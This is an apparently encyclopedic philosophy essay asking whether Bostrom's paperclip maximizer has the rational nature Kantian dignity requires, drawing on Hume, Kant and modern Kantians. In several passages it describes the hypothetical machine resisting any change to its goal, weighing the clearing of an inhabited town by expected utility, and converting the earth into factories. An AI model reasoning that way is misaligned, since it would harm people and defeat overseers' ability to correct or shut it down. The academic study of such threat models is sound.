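# Whether a paperclip maximizer has the rational nature that Kantian dignity requires

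## The paperclip maximizer, Humean reason and Kantian dignity

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant defined dignity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as a worth that is above all price and has no equivalent. Kantians hold that persons have dignity because of their rational nature, which they often describe as the capacity to set and evaluate ends, and that nobody may therefore treat a person merely as a means. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it is better than any human at working out how. It is rational in one familiar sense, since it finds the best means to its goal. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reason involves anything more than finding means to goals, and the machine's claim to dignity depends on the answer.

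### The machine and its arithmetic

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of a paperclip maximizer to show that an artificial intellect need not share human motives. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, with the sole goal of manufacturing paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers built such a system by mistake, it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would not need malice to destroy human beings, because it could use their atoms to make paperclips.

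Decision theory gives the example a precise form. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, the machine's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips and to how many seconds each one lasts. If we ignore duration, utility is the number of paperclips. Suppose the machine must choose a site for a plant. Site A is empty land and will yield 1,000,000 paperclips for certain. Site B is an inhabited town, and the machine has a 60 per cent chance of clearing out the residents. If it succeeds, the site will yield 2,000,000 paperclips; if they hold out, it will yield 100,000.

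EU(A) = 1.0 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

EU(B) = 0.6 × 2,000,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 = 1,240,000

The machine picks B. The residents affect its calculation only through the chance that they will get in the way. If that chance rose enough to push the odds of clearing the town below about 47 per cent, the machine would pick A and leave the town alone while the odds stayed that low.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is reasoning about the means to given ends. Its classic axioms concern how preferences fit together. For instance, an agent that prefers a first gamble to a second, and the second to a third, must prefer the first to the third. The axioms don't restrict what the preferences are for, so a paperclip maximizer, a paperclip minimizer and a saint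 could all satisfy them equally well. Some critics doubt that an agent can always compare two goods, and others think that it may reasonably avoid risk more than the theory allows, but these disputes concern how to weigh outcomes and leave open which outcomes are worth caring about.

Bostrom also explained why such an agent would keep its goal. An agent with the top goal X judges every option by its effect on X, including the option of changing its goal. Becoming an agent that pursues Y will usually lead to less X, so the agent declines. A later paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), lists exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its agreements as a new final goal, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. But a maximizer would make this change because it promised more paperclips. The maximizer revises its plans whenever it learns something, and it might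 even rewrite its goal, but it has no independent standard for judging its final end (what it pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else). A system of this kind is an instrumental optimizer, and the paperclip maximizer is the standard example. Human beings may well be different. Bostrom remarked that evolution left people with competing drives, desires and ideals, and often no identifiable top goal.

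### Hume: reason in the service of passion

The machine fits an account of reason that the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued that reason and passion cannot fight for control of the will, contrary to the old opinion that they do and that virtuous people let reason win. Some reasoning, as in mathematics, traces relations between ideas. It guides action only when it serves some purpose, as when a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay. Other reasoning discovers causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another does not move a person to act unless he already cares about one of the two. Reason alone therefore supplies no impulse to act, and since only an impulse can hold back another impulse, reason cannot oppose a passion either. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of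 the passions."

Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot contradict the truth because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable, but only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgment, not the passion. Someone who craves a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent will stop craving it once he learns that it doesn't. Otherwise, no passion is contrary to reason. Hume's most famous example is that reason does not forbid a person to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on the finger. He adds that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the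 least uneasiness. This second example is quoted less often, but it shows that he was not recommending selfishness.

With paperclips in place of the finger, Hume's example nearly describes Bostrom's machine. The machine makes a mistake if it plans a mine around an iron deposit that does not exist, and it will correct the plan when it finds out. But on Hume's account, it makes no mistake in ranking a universe of paperclips above a universe with people in it.

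Hume's account of motivation fits a paperclip maximizer imperfectly. His passions belong to creatures that feel, and he held that desire and aversion arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, whereas a utility function could operate in a program that feels nothing. The closest things in his psychology to a machine's goal are the "calm" passions, such as the love of life, which people know more by their effects than by any sensation and easily mistake for reason. But in both Hume's account and the maximizer, something other than reason sets the end, and reason looks for the means. Philosophers call this general view Humean, and it holds that instrumental reason is the only kind of practical reason.

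The same division appears in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He thought Hume's views could support the thesis but that it did not depend on them. Later writers have used its name for a mixture of claims about skill, motivation and justification. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) concluded in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that designers who want a system to have good goals must put them there, because a very intelligent system will use its intelligence to achieve its goal and will not come to see the goal as pointless.

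### Kant: price and dignity

Kant agreed that much practical reasoning serves ends that come from outside reason. He called the commands of such reasoning hypothetical imperatives, which take the form "I ought to do this because I will something else". Every rule the maximizer follows has this form. But Kant thought reason could also command by itself. A person who avoids lying because they want a good reputation obeys a hypothetical imperative. If there is such a thing as morality, the same person ought not to lie even when the lie would bring no disgrace. This is a categorical imperative, which binds people whatever they want.

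Kant argued that such an imperative needs something whose worth does not depend on anybody's wants. Objects of desire cannot fill this role, because their worth disappears along with the desire. A paperclip, for example, is worth a little to someone with loose papers, everything to the maximizer, and nothing in a world that contains neither. Kant proposed rational nature instead. He called beings without reason things, which have only relative worth as means, and rational beings persons, who exist as ends in themselves. From this he derived the Formula of Humanity: act so that you use humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

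The word "merely" matters because people often use one another as means without doing wrong, as when a customer buys bread from a baker. Kant gave the contrasting example of a man who borrows money on a promise he intends to break. The lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment or share the borrower's end, so the borrower uses him merely as a means.

Kant's distinction between price and dignity expresses the same thought in terms of exchange. A thing has dignity, rather than a price, if nothing else can take its place. Skill and industry in labour have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant called an affective price, because they please people's taste. Keeping promises, and benevolence from principle, have an inner worth that does not depend on their results. The paperclip maximizer offers superb skill at production, which in Kant's scheme would earn it a very high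 price but no dignity.

Many present-day Kantians treat dignity as a status. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that "the status of humanity" is a better phrase than "the value of humanity". Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, distinguishes status dignity, which a being either has or lacks, from achievement dignity, which people gain and lose by how they live. The dispute about the maximizer concerns status dignity. Even a murderer has status dignity, so monstrous behavior would not show that the maximizer lacks it. Neither would the fact that the maximizer is not human, since Kant ascribed dignity to "every rational being" and declined to base morality on anything peculiar to human nature.

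### The Kantian reply

Anyone who wants to deny the maximizer dignity on Kantian grounds must therefore find something missing from its reason. The natural place to look is its relation to its own goal:

1. Dignity belongs only to beings that can set ends and evaluate them.
2. An instrumental optimizer, such as the paperclip maximizer, cannot do this.
3. So the paperclip maximizer has no dignity.

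To set an end is to adopt it by one's own choice, rather than being built or caused to pursue it. To evaluate an end is to judge whether a final end is worth pursuing by some standard other than that end itself. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

A Kantian can cite, for the first premise, Kant's remark that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in that it "sets itself an end". Pursuing a goal is plainly not enough, since a thermostat does that in a loose sense, as the blogger Doug Smith observes in *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*. But Kant also named morality as the condition of being an end in itself, and autonomy as the ground of dignity, and his interpreters dispute which capacity he meant by rational nature.

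Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, makes a claim close to the second premise. Wright holds that machine agents always act on whichever incentives best satisfy the performance measures their programmers gave them, and cannot freely choose which incentive to take as their reason. On this view, a machine programmed to do what is right still could not choose it because it is right. Wright states this in a note to a discussion of how machines ought to model human agency, and offers little argument for it. The claim is also much broader than the Kantian reply needs, since it covers every programmed agent, while the second premise concerns only systems that by definition have no standard for judging their final goal. Such a system cannot evaluate its final end, so the definition secures half of the premise. The other half, that the system cannot set ends, is less obvious, because the maximizer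 adopts countless subordinate goals, such as building a plant or opening a mine, without anyone telling it to.

### What depends on the machine's status

The residents of the town on site B might protest that friendship, music and the rest of human life are better than paperclips. To defend this claim, they would need a standard for ranking final ends, and a Humean will deny that reason supplies one. They might instead appeal to their rights and say that nobody may kill them or drive them out, whatever anyone's goals are worth. The second protest is attractive to people who distrust claims that human values are superior, and the wording of international law supports it. As Formosa notes, the International Covenants on Human Rights of 1966 describe rights as deriving "from the inherent dignity of the human person".

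But if rights rest on dignity, and dignity on rational nature, then any other being with that nature has the same rights. The residents therefore need to know whether the maximizer has it. If it does, their own claim still holds, because one person's dignity does not permit using another person merely as a means. However, they would need the kind of justification required for doing something similar to a person before they could delete the maximizer, confine it or rewrite its goal for human convenience. If the maximizer lacks dignity, it has no right to keep running.

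The Kantian reply has its own drawback, because Kant held that imperatives can apply only to rational beings. If the maximizer is not rational in the relevant sense, it has no duty to respect the residents, and its arrival is more like a flood than a crime. Their only valid complaint would be against the people who built the machine or let it loose.

Neither the thought experiment nor the arguments about dignity settle whether the maximizer is conscious. Bostrom wrote of the inner life of an artificial intellect "if it has one". Consciousness could matter a great deal on other grounds. Smith's *Two Ways to Matter* treats the capacity to feel and the capacity for autonomy as separate bases of moral standing. A maximizer that could suffer might have a claim against cruelty, much as a dog does, even if the Kantian reply is sound and it has no dignity.

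## Rational nature: which capacity gives a being dignity

The Kantian reply starts from the premise that dignity belongs only to beings that can set and evaluate ends. Kant never settled on a single description of such beings. In the Formula of Humanity he wrote of "humanity", and elsewhere he connected dignity with setting ends, the capacity for morality, freedom and a good will. Which of these he had in mind rarely matters for most human adults, who can set ends, understand moral demands and act on them, but it matters a great deal for a paperclip maximizer, which may be able to do only some of these things.

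The evidence is mostly a handful of sentences, which scholars cite by volume and page of the standard German edition. For example, 4:437 is page 437 of volume 4, which contains the *Groundwork*. The passages at 6:387, 6:392 and 6:434 are from *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant's later book on law and virtue. In *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, Kumar (2021) sorts interpreters of these sentences into camps and finds that no camp can account for everything Kant wrote.

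### The capacity to set ends

Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood hold that the capacity to set ends is enough for dignity. Kumar reports that Wood thinks the basic act of a rational being is to set ends and regard them as good, and that whoever does this must already think of himself as an end. Korsgaard argues back from the value of the things people choose to the value of the people who choose them. Fasoro (2018), in *The 'New Kant' on the Fundamental Value of Rational Nature*, groups both with Barbara Herman and Thomas Hill, and attributes to all four the view that people have dignity because they can set ends or act for reasons, whether or not they act well.

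Those who think the capacity to set ends gives a being dignity cite Kant's remark that rational nature "sets itself an end" (4:437). Kant also says human beings have a duty to raise themselves from animality towards humanity, which alone makes them capable of setting ends (6:387). He is most explicit at 6:392, where he writes, "The capacity to set an end—any end whatsoever—is what characterizes humanity." Making paperclips would certainly be such an end. If "humanity" means the same in this passage as in the Formula of Humanity, someone who sets a trivial or wicked end has as much dignity as someone who sets a noble one.

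Bader argues that Wood and others misread 4:437. Kant wrote of "an end" in the singular, and Bader takes him to mean one particular end that rational nature sets for everybody. On this reading, the end is an existing thing that limits what people may do in pursuit of their goals, rather than a goal to bring about, such as a finished bridge. The singular proves little by itself, since "a bird builds itself a nest" is a remark about birds in general. But Kant's subsequent contrast between an end to be produced and a self-sufficient end fits Bader's reading well.

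The other two sentences look different in context. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, points out that in both places Kant was distinguishing human beings from animals and explaining why people should develop their abilities. Both times he added a duty to develop a commitment to morality. Dean concludes that humanity must include such a commitment. A more cautious conclusion is that a feature, such as the ability to cook, can distinguish human beings from animals without giving them dignity.

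### The capacity for morality

Henry Allison and Jens Timmermann base dignity on the capacity for morality. Kumar explains that Allison means the capacity to recognize and obey the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. A being with this capacity is subject to the moral law even if it never obeys it, so a cheat has dignity because he could have been honest.

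The main text for this view is 4:435, where Kant wrote that only morality, and "humanity so far as it is capable of morality", has dignity. He had just called morality the condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself. Kumar objects that Kant attributes dignity to morality as well as to the capacity for it, so the capacity cannot fully account for dignity. He also observes that a condition might be necessary without being sufficient. Neither point supports attributing dignity to the maximizer, because if the capacity for morality is even a necessary condition of dignity, a being without it has none.

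Later in the *Groundwork* (4:440), Kant located the dignity of humanity in its capacity to make universal law, provided that it is also subject to the law it makes. A page earlier, he wrote that a rational being that was not a lawmaker would have to think of itself as subject only to the natural law of its needs. He called this condition heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from some object it wants instead of giving the law to itself.

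The maximizer is a nearly pure case of heteronomy, because all its rules, from buying iron to guarding the power supply, are hypothetical imperatives that depend on the paperclip goal.

A paperclip maximizer might still know a good deal about morality. To predict how people would behave, it could work out which actions they would think wrong and why. It could see that a policy of making false promises would defeat itself if everybody adopted it, since nobody would believe a promise. It might even keep its own promises for years, as long as a reputation for honesty brought in more iron. Bader distinguishes between acting on principles that everyone could adopt and acting on them because everyone could adopt them. Only the second requires what Kant called pure practical reason, in which reason itself supplies a motive instead of merely serving one. A conclusion about what is right can affect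 the maximizer's decisions only as information about other people.

On this reading, dignity depends more on a being's capacity to evaluate its ends than on its capacity to set them. A being capable of morality can ask whether a goal is permissible and drop it if it is not. It judges the goal by the moral law, which does not depend on that goal. The maximizer has no such independent standard, so it lacks dignity whether or not it sets ends.

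### Three passages against mere cleverness

Critics of Korsgaard and Wood often cite passages where Kant seems to deny that intelligence gives a being any special worth, but these passages don't all prove the same thing.

The most damaging passage is 6:434, where Kant explicitly mentions setting ends. He grants that human beings have an advantage over other animals because they have understanding and can set themselves ends. But in Bader's translation, this gives a person only "an outer value due to his usefulness", which Kant calls a price and says can be higher in one man than in another. For Kant, morally practical reason is what raises a person above price. Bader concludes that a being that could set ends, and even act on principles, but lacked morally practical reason would be a mere thing.

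In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant denies that reason raises human beings in worth above animals if it only does for them what instinct does for animals (5:61–62). A few paragraphs later, he describes how reason would work if it had to begin from an object of desire. It would find out what gives pleasure and then look for the means to get it, and those means would be good only relative to the desire. This counts against basing dignity on mere skill at finding means. It doesn't count against basing dignity on the capacity to set ends, because in Kant's example instinct sets the end and reason only serves it.

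The maximizer has no biological instincts and perhaps no pleasures, but its programmers gave it the paperclip goal as nature gave animals hunger. It uses its intelligence to pursue that goal as a fox uses cunning to get food. The maximizer is far more successful, but Kant's comparison concerns what reason is used for, regardless of how well it works.

Some of Kant's plainest statements on this question come from notes that a student named Feyerabend took at his lectures on natural right in 1784, when Kant was writing the *Groundwork*. Fasoro quotes a remark (27:1321) that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, not because they have reason, which is only a means. Bacin (2020), in *End in Itself, Freedom, and Autonomy*, adds that reason is still a necessary condition in the notes, because a being without it could not be conscious of its own existence or reflect on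 it. According to the opening paragraph, animals have no value in themselves for this reason (*Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend*, trans. Rauscher and Westphal, 2016).

The maximizer can probably satisfy part of the condition about reason. It must represent itself in its plans, since it can't make many paperclips after somebody switches it off, but this may not amount to being conscious of its existence. Freedom is the larger obstacle. According to the notes, if a person's actions belonged to the mechanism of nature, their grounds would lie outside him. According to a second set of student notes, which Fasoro also quotes, animals can choose, but not freely, because stimuli necessitate their choices. The maximizer chooses site B because 1,240,000 is more than 1,000,000, and with those figures and that goal it could not have chosen site A.

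A sceptic might reply that human brains are part of nature too, and that human choices may be just as necessary. Kant thought nobody could prove from the outside that any being is free, humans included. In the *Groundwork*, he asks instead how a being must think when it acts. He argues that a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is free for practical purposes, and that we cannot conceive of a faculty of reason that knowingly takes its direction from outside itself. The maximizer's reason seems to do this. The maximizer may treat both building sites as open to it while it compares them, but to describe its own reasoning accurately, it would have to state that the paperclip goal decides every comparison.

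The notes are useful support for a view that Kant also published, but it would be unwise to base a theory of dignity on them alone. They are a student's record of what Kant said, and the only notes that survive from his courses on natural right. As Bacin explains, Kant wanted to show his class what law is based on, so he treated freedom mainly as independence from outside control and hardly explained autonomy. *Kants subjektivistische Begründung von Moral und Freiheit im Naturrecht Feyerabend (2021)*, a study of the same notes, finds in them a defence of morality that rests on the subjective needs of finite human reason and has no parallel in Kant's major published works. Bacin disagrees and thinks the need belongs to reason as such.

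### How the end-setting readers can answer

A defender of Korsgaard and Wood can reply that all three passages rely on too weak a notion of setting an end. On this view, to set an end is to adopt it freely, so a being whose desires or programming supply its goals has not set them. Herman's position, as Fasoro describes it, is similar: the ends of a being that can act for reasons "cannot be given but adopted". Paul Guyer regards freedom as the source of dignity and setting ends as one of the basic expressions of freedom. The remark about freedom in the Feyerabend notes would then support the end-setting reading, and the remark about instinct would not count against it.

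The reply is harder to defend at 6:434, where Kant says that human beings set themselves ends but that this gives them only a price, not dignity. The best explanation is that he is considering them there merely as clever animals. Kumar points to a similar passage at 6:418, where Kant considers the same human being in two ways. Reason can cause a person, considered as a natural being with reason, to act in the world, but the idea of obligation arises only when the person is considered as a being with inner freedom. A defender can say that the ends at 6:434 are those of the natural being, and that only free choice of an end gives a person dignity.

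This answer is coherent, but it makes the end-setting reading much less independent of morality. Kant used the same words at 6:434 and 6:392, so defenders of the reading must say that "set" has a different meaning in the sentence that supports them than in the one that doesn't. And if setting an end in the full sense requires freedom, every being that does so would also be capable of morality, because Kant claimed at 4:447 that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. The two camps would then give dignity to the same beings and disagree only about why they have it.

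Kumar finds it unclear whether Guyer means the simple freedom to choose one thing over another or the more demanding freedom to follow the moral law. Guyer condemns suicide because it destroys the possibility of any further free acts, which suggests he means the simple kind. Simple freedom might be easier for a machine to have, but comparing options and selecting one would not be enough, because a chess program does that.

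### A good will

Dean requires more than a capacity. He thinks the end in itself is a good will, by which he means the will of a rational being committed to morality. His argument combines two of Kant's claims: nothing except a good will is good without qualification, and nothing except humanity is an end in itself.

An end in itself has value for everyone, whatever they happen to want. Dean infers that it has value in all circumstances, which is what it means to be good without qualification. Conversely, if something has value in all circumstances, its value cannot come from anybody's inclinations, because there might be a time when nobody had the right ones. It therefore has absolute value and is an end in itself. Kant thought that only humanity is an end in itself and that only a good will is good without qualification, so if anything that is one is also the other, humanity is a good will.

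Joshua Glasgow accepts the second half of the argument and rejects the first. He thinks humanity has a moral status that other people must respect, whereas goodness belongs to things worth preserving, promoting or bringing about. On this view, good people and people with bad wills are two kinds of end in themselves. Dean replies that Kant used the same German word, *Wert*, for the worth of humanity and of goodness, and sometimes described humanity as an ideal for each person to strive towards. He also thinks that "capable" at 4:435 can refer to an ability someone has developed, as when we call a person a capable manager. He adds that if the bare capacity for morality already had the highest value, there would be no reason to develop it.

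That last argument works only if dignity is a value that people should try to increase. If dignity is instead a status like the right to vote, merely having a capacity can be enough for it, and people can still have good reason to use that capacity well. Adults have the right to vote whether or not they know anything about politics, and this gives them no reason to remain ignorant.

A more serious objection, from Bader, is that people make their wills good or bad by what they choose, so a good will cannot be what brings them under the moral law before they choose. Duties to oneself show the problem most clearly. Suppose a man ruins his mind with drink and so treats himself merely as a means to pleasure. If he had dignity only while his will was good, this act would remove it. He would then have mistreated nobody with dignity, and so violated no duty to himself. Critics in Kumar's survey add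 that Kant expected people to respect even the vicious.

On Dean's reading, only beings committed to morality have dignity. This excludes the maximizer, but it also excludes a human swindler who has no such commitment. Dean's reading is therefore the least useful one for anyone who wants to defend all the residents of the town.

### Dignity as a status

The dispute between Dean and Glasgow depends partly on what sort of thing dignity is. Bader calls it a status because, in his account, valuable things are states of affairs that people should bring about, such as someone's happiness, while persons already exist and others must respect them. A principle must be acceptable to the beings who have dignity. For example, someone who borrows money must act on a principle that the lender could act on too. If he borrows a shovel, he owes the shovel nothing, though he may owe something to its owner.

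Whether dignity is a value or a status matters for machines because values can usually be added up, and software is easy to copy. If dignity were a value and the maximizer had it, a million copies might have a million times as much, enough to outweigh the dignity of everyone in a small town. Bader notes that even an infinite value would only rule out trading persons for things, not trading some persons for others. A status doesn't add up in this way, so two people together have no greater right than one to use a third as a mere tool.

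Dignity is no easier to get on Bader's account, which bases it on the capacity to act morally and requires that respect be owed in both directions. If the maximizer lacks that capacity, it is outside the group whose members owe one another respect. The residents need not ask whether their plans for it could serve as universal laws, and it owes them nothing. It would still have a price, as everything does in Bader's view, including persons.

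Oliver Sensen agrees that dignity does not explain why people must respect one another, but he also denies that any feature of human beings is the ground of dignity. According to Kumar, Sensen thinks human beings have dignity because the moral law requires respect for them. Kumar objects that Kant called autonomy the ground of dignity at 4:436. Sensen's view also leaves open whether the moral law requires respect for machines. In Fasoro's summary, Sensen distinguishes an initial dignity, which people have through their capacity for freedom, from a realized dignity, which they achieve by rising above their animal nature. On this distinction, a machine with no capacity for freedom would not have even initial dignity.

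### What each reading implies for the maximizer

| Ground of dignity | Defender | Does the maximizer have dignity? | Does the answer depend on what "setting" means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to set ends | Korsgaard, Wood | Yes, if choosing subordinate goals is enough; no, if a being must freely adopt its final ends | Yes |
| Freedom | Guyer | No, if its goal necessitates its choices | No, but it depends on what freedom is |
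| Capacity for morality | Allison, Timmermann, Bader | No | No |
| A good will | Dean | No, and neither do some human beings | No |
| The moral law's demand for respect | Sensen | No, if the law demands respect only for free beings | No |

The maximizer's best chance of qualifying is under the weakest version of the end-setting reading, since it chooses its own subordinate goals. But a car's navigation system also does this when it picks a motorway junction to aim for on the way to an airport, so this standard would implausibly give the navigation system dignity too. Wood also requires a rational being to regard its ends as good. The maximizer assigns a high number to paperclips, but it is far from clear that this amounts to regarding them as good.

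A version that requires a being to choose its final ends excludes the navigation system and seems to exclude the maximizer. The case is harder if the maximizer adopts a new final goal, as Bostrom allowed that an agent might. Suppose it makes keeping its agreements a final goal in order to get a better price for iron. Some end-setting readers might count this as setting an end, because the maximizer adopted the goal itself, rather than getting it from a programmer, and now pursues it for its own sake. It would change nothing for Allison, Timmermann and Bader, because the machine adopted the goal as a way of getting iron and still could not ask whether either of its goals was permissible.

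## Merely instrumental reason: whether such a being is possible

By definition, the paperclip maximizer reasons very well about means but has no other capacity for practical reason. Some Kantians doubt that such a being is possible. If they are right, a machine that cannot evaluate its ends does not truly reason about means. Kant himself seems to have found such a being conceivable, though he said so only in a footnote.

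### Kant's most rational mortal being

Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), divided the human predisposition to good into three parts. Animality covers the drives to survive, to have and raise children, and to live in company, none of which requires reason. Humanity is a kind of self-love that requires reason, because people judge how happy they are by comparing themselves with others. They also want others to think well of them. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive. Someone with personality can return a lost wallet because it is right, without hoping for a reward.

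Animality requires no reason. Humanity rests on practical reason that only serves other incentives. Personality rests on reason that is practical of itself, meaning it can move the will without relying on a desire.

In the footnote at 6:26, Kant explained why he treated personality separately. He wrote that even if a being has reason, it does not follow, "at least, not so far as we can see", that its will can act on the mere thought that a principle is fit to be a universal law. He suggested that even the most rational mortal being in the world might need incentives from objects of desire before it could choose anything. It could reflect perfectly on the greatest sum of its incentives and on the means to satisfy them "without ever suspecting the possibility of such a thing as" an absolutely binding moral law.

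Kant's merely instrumental reasoner closely resembles the paperclip maximizer. Both add up what they stand to gain and look for the best way to get it. The maximizer has one goal rather than many desires to balance, and it lacks the envy and rivalry that Kant included under humanity. But its reason also serves an incentive that did not come from reason, and Kant used this feature to distinguish humanity from personality.

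Kant also denied that such a being could discover the moral law by thinking harder. Unless people found the law within themselves, he wrote, no amount of reasoning would produce it or win their will over to it. Greater intelligence would therefore not give the maximizer a moral motive.

The maximizer would not be evil in Kant's sense either. In another note in *Religion*, Kant gave moral goodness the value *a*. He reasoned that if the moral law were no incentive for human beings, a failure to agree with it would be a mere absence of good, with the value 0. Because the law does move human beings, they can fail to follow it only through a contrary motive, and their failure has the value −*a*. The law would not move a merely instrumental being, so if such a being destroyed a town, its failure to follow the law would have the value 0.

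Kant qualifies the footnote with "so far as we can see," which limits what it establishes. He claims that having reason does not by itself guarantee personality, but he does not prove that a being could have reason without personality, just as finding no contradiction in a description does not prove that anything could fit it.

### Wood's objection and Kahn's reply

Allen Wood thinks the footnote is a mistake. According to *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (Kahn, 2013), Wood defines humanity as the capacity to set ends and organize them, for example into a plan for a happy life. He argues that to organize its ends, a being must compare their value, which requires awareness of some standard. But if Kant was right, morality is the foundation of all standards of value. Any being with humanity can therefore recognize morality and respond to it, so it also has personality.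 On this view, Kant's most rational mortal being could not exist, because it could not decide which desires to satisfy without a standard that depends on morality.

Two steps in this argument are doubtful. The first is from ranking outcomes to judging their value. To rank site B above site A, the maximizer needs a number for each outcome, but it doesn't need an opinion about what is worth having. Wood could fairly reply that such a ranking is not a comparison of value, but then the argument covers only beings that judge value and leaves open whether a being could merely rank outcomes. The second doubtful step is from the claim that a standard of value rests on morality to the claim that any being who uses the standard recognizes this. Children learn to add without learning what arithmetic rests on, and a being might likewise use a standard of value without recognizing its basis in morality.

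Kahn defends the footnote in a different way. He points out that Wood's definition of humanity comes from several of Kant's works but not from *Religion*, and that Kant did not always use the word in the same sense. Kahn argues that in *Religion* humanity means only instrumental reason. A being with only this kind of reason would choose means to the ends its desires supplied, but would not set ends. So on Kahn's reading, Kant was not claiming that a being could set ends and still be incapable of morality, which is the claim Wood found implausible.

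Kant's description of the most rational mortal being supports Kahn, since incentives determine that being's end and reflection finds the means. But the being also works out the greatest sum of its incentives. This is much the same as planning for happiness, which Wood counts as organizing ends, so Kahn has to say that even this planning is only a search for means.

For Kahn, a being with only instrumental reason is choosing means when it adopts subordinate goals, however many it adopts. If he is right, the Kantian reply gains some support, because the maximizer is not setting ends when it adopts such goals, though it could seem to be.

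### From negative freedom to positive freedom

Kahn and Wood agree that any being that can set ends is capable of morality. Kahn bases this on an argument in the third section of the *Groundwork*, where Kant distinguished two senses of freedom. Negative freedom is the will's power to act without being determined by outside causes, which include the being's own inclinations. Positive freedom is autonomy, the will's power to give itself a law. Kant argued that a being with negative freedom must also have positive freedom.

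Kant's argument begins with the idea that a will is a kind of cause. Causes produce their effects according to laws, and if a will followed no law, its actions would be accidents. But a free will cannot follow laws of nature, because something outside it would then determine what it did, so it must give itself its law. It cannot take the content of this law from an object it happens to want, or the object would determine the will after all. The law can therefore require only that the will's principles have the form of a universal law, which is what the categorical imperative demands. Kant gave a short version in *Religion*, where he wrote that a free being exempt from the moral law would be a cause operating without any laws, which he considered a contradiction.

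The hardest step to accept is that a law a being gives itself must be the moral law. Imagine a free being that adopts the rule "make as many paperclips as possible" and obeys it for the rest of its life. Kant would say that it has taken its law from paperclips. But if it could have adopted a different rule, it is not obvious that paperclips determined its choice.

The maximizer did not adopt its rule freely, so it is not a test of Kant's argument from negative to positive freedom. On Kahn's account, a being with purely instrumental reason lacks even negative freedom, because its desires fix what it pursues. Such a being has no will in Kant's sense, and the argument does not apply to it.

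Kahn takes the footnote as a warning about how little people can know of their own freedom. In Kant's view, it would be irrational for a person to believe that she is not free. But it is logically possible that she isn't, and that what she experiences as setting an end is the working of a mechanism. Kahn accepts that human beings might all be merely instrumental reasoners. In that case, on any reading where dignity requires freedom, the residents of the town would have no more dignity than the machine. They could still appeal to Kant's argument that a being that must think of itself as free when it acts is free for practical purposes.

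Kahn doesn't settle whether purely instrumental reason is possible. He says that perhaps any instrumentally rational being must also respond to the moral law, but he considers this contentious.

### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard goes further and argues that instrumental reason cannot exist alone. Most philosophers assume the instrumental principle, that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends. They disagree only about whether practical reason requires anything else. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard asks why anyone should obey the principle.

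Her argument depends on the idea that a principle can guide people only if they could violate it. In one example, a woman resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters, but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. We would naturally say that she failed to take the means to her end. But if a person's end is simply whatever she wants most at the time, then the woman's end at that moment was to escape, and walking away was an excellent means to it. Whatever she had done, we could have named an end that it served, so she could not have violated the principle of taking the means to her ends.

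For the woman to have failed, riding must still have been her end while she was walking away from it. The strength of her desire cannot explain why it was still her end, since her fear was stronger. Korsgaard thinks the woman must have thought she had a reason to ride. To stay committed to an end despite temptation, people need to be able to tell themselves why they are pursuing it, and having wanted it yesterday is not enough. They therefore need norms for adopting ends. Without such norms, nothing they did would count as failing to take the means, and the instrumental principle would require nothing of them. Korsgaard concludes that it is incoherent to treat this principle as the only requirement of practical reason.

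Her most difficult case is the "heroic existentialist," who commits himself to an end without first believing there is anything good about it. She argues that even he must regard his decision as giving him a reason. The maximizer is not a heroic existentialist, because it never decided to make paperclips its end.

Korsgaard then connects the instrumental principle with morality. In her view, people who treat their own decisions as reasons are giving laws to themselves, and this is the autonomy from which Kant derived the categorical imperative. The roller coaster example does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows at most that a being needs some norm for its ends, and that norm could be a bad one. A miser who believes that everyone ought to hoard gold has such a norm. To show that he is also committed to morality, Korsgaard needs further arguments about what makes any norm binding.

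### Whether the instrumental principle needs support

Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, objects that Kant did not hold Korsgaard's view. In the *Groundwork*, Kant called hypothetical imperatives analytic because the idea of willing an end contains the idea of willing the necessary means. The categorical imperative is synthetic, so it cannot be derived from a concept in this way. Korsgaard gets her result by analysing the concept of a rational agent, but Kant analysed only the concept of willing an end. He also thought that people can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end, but cannot escape the moral law.

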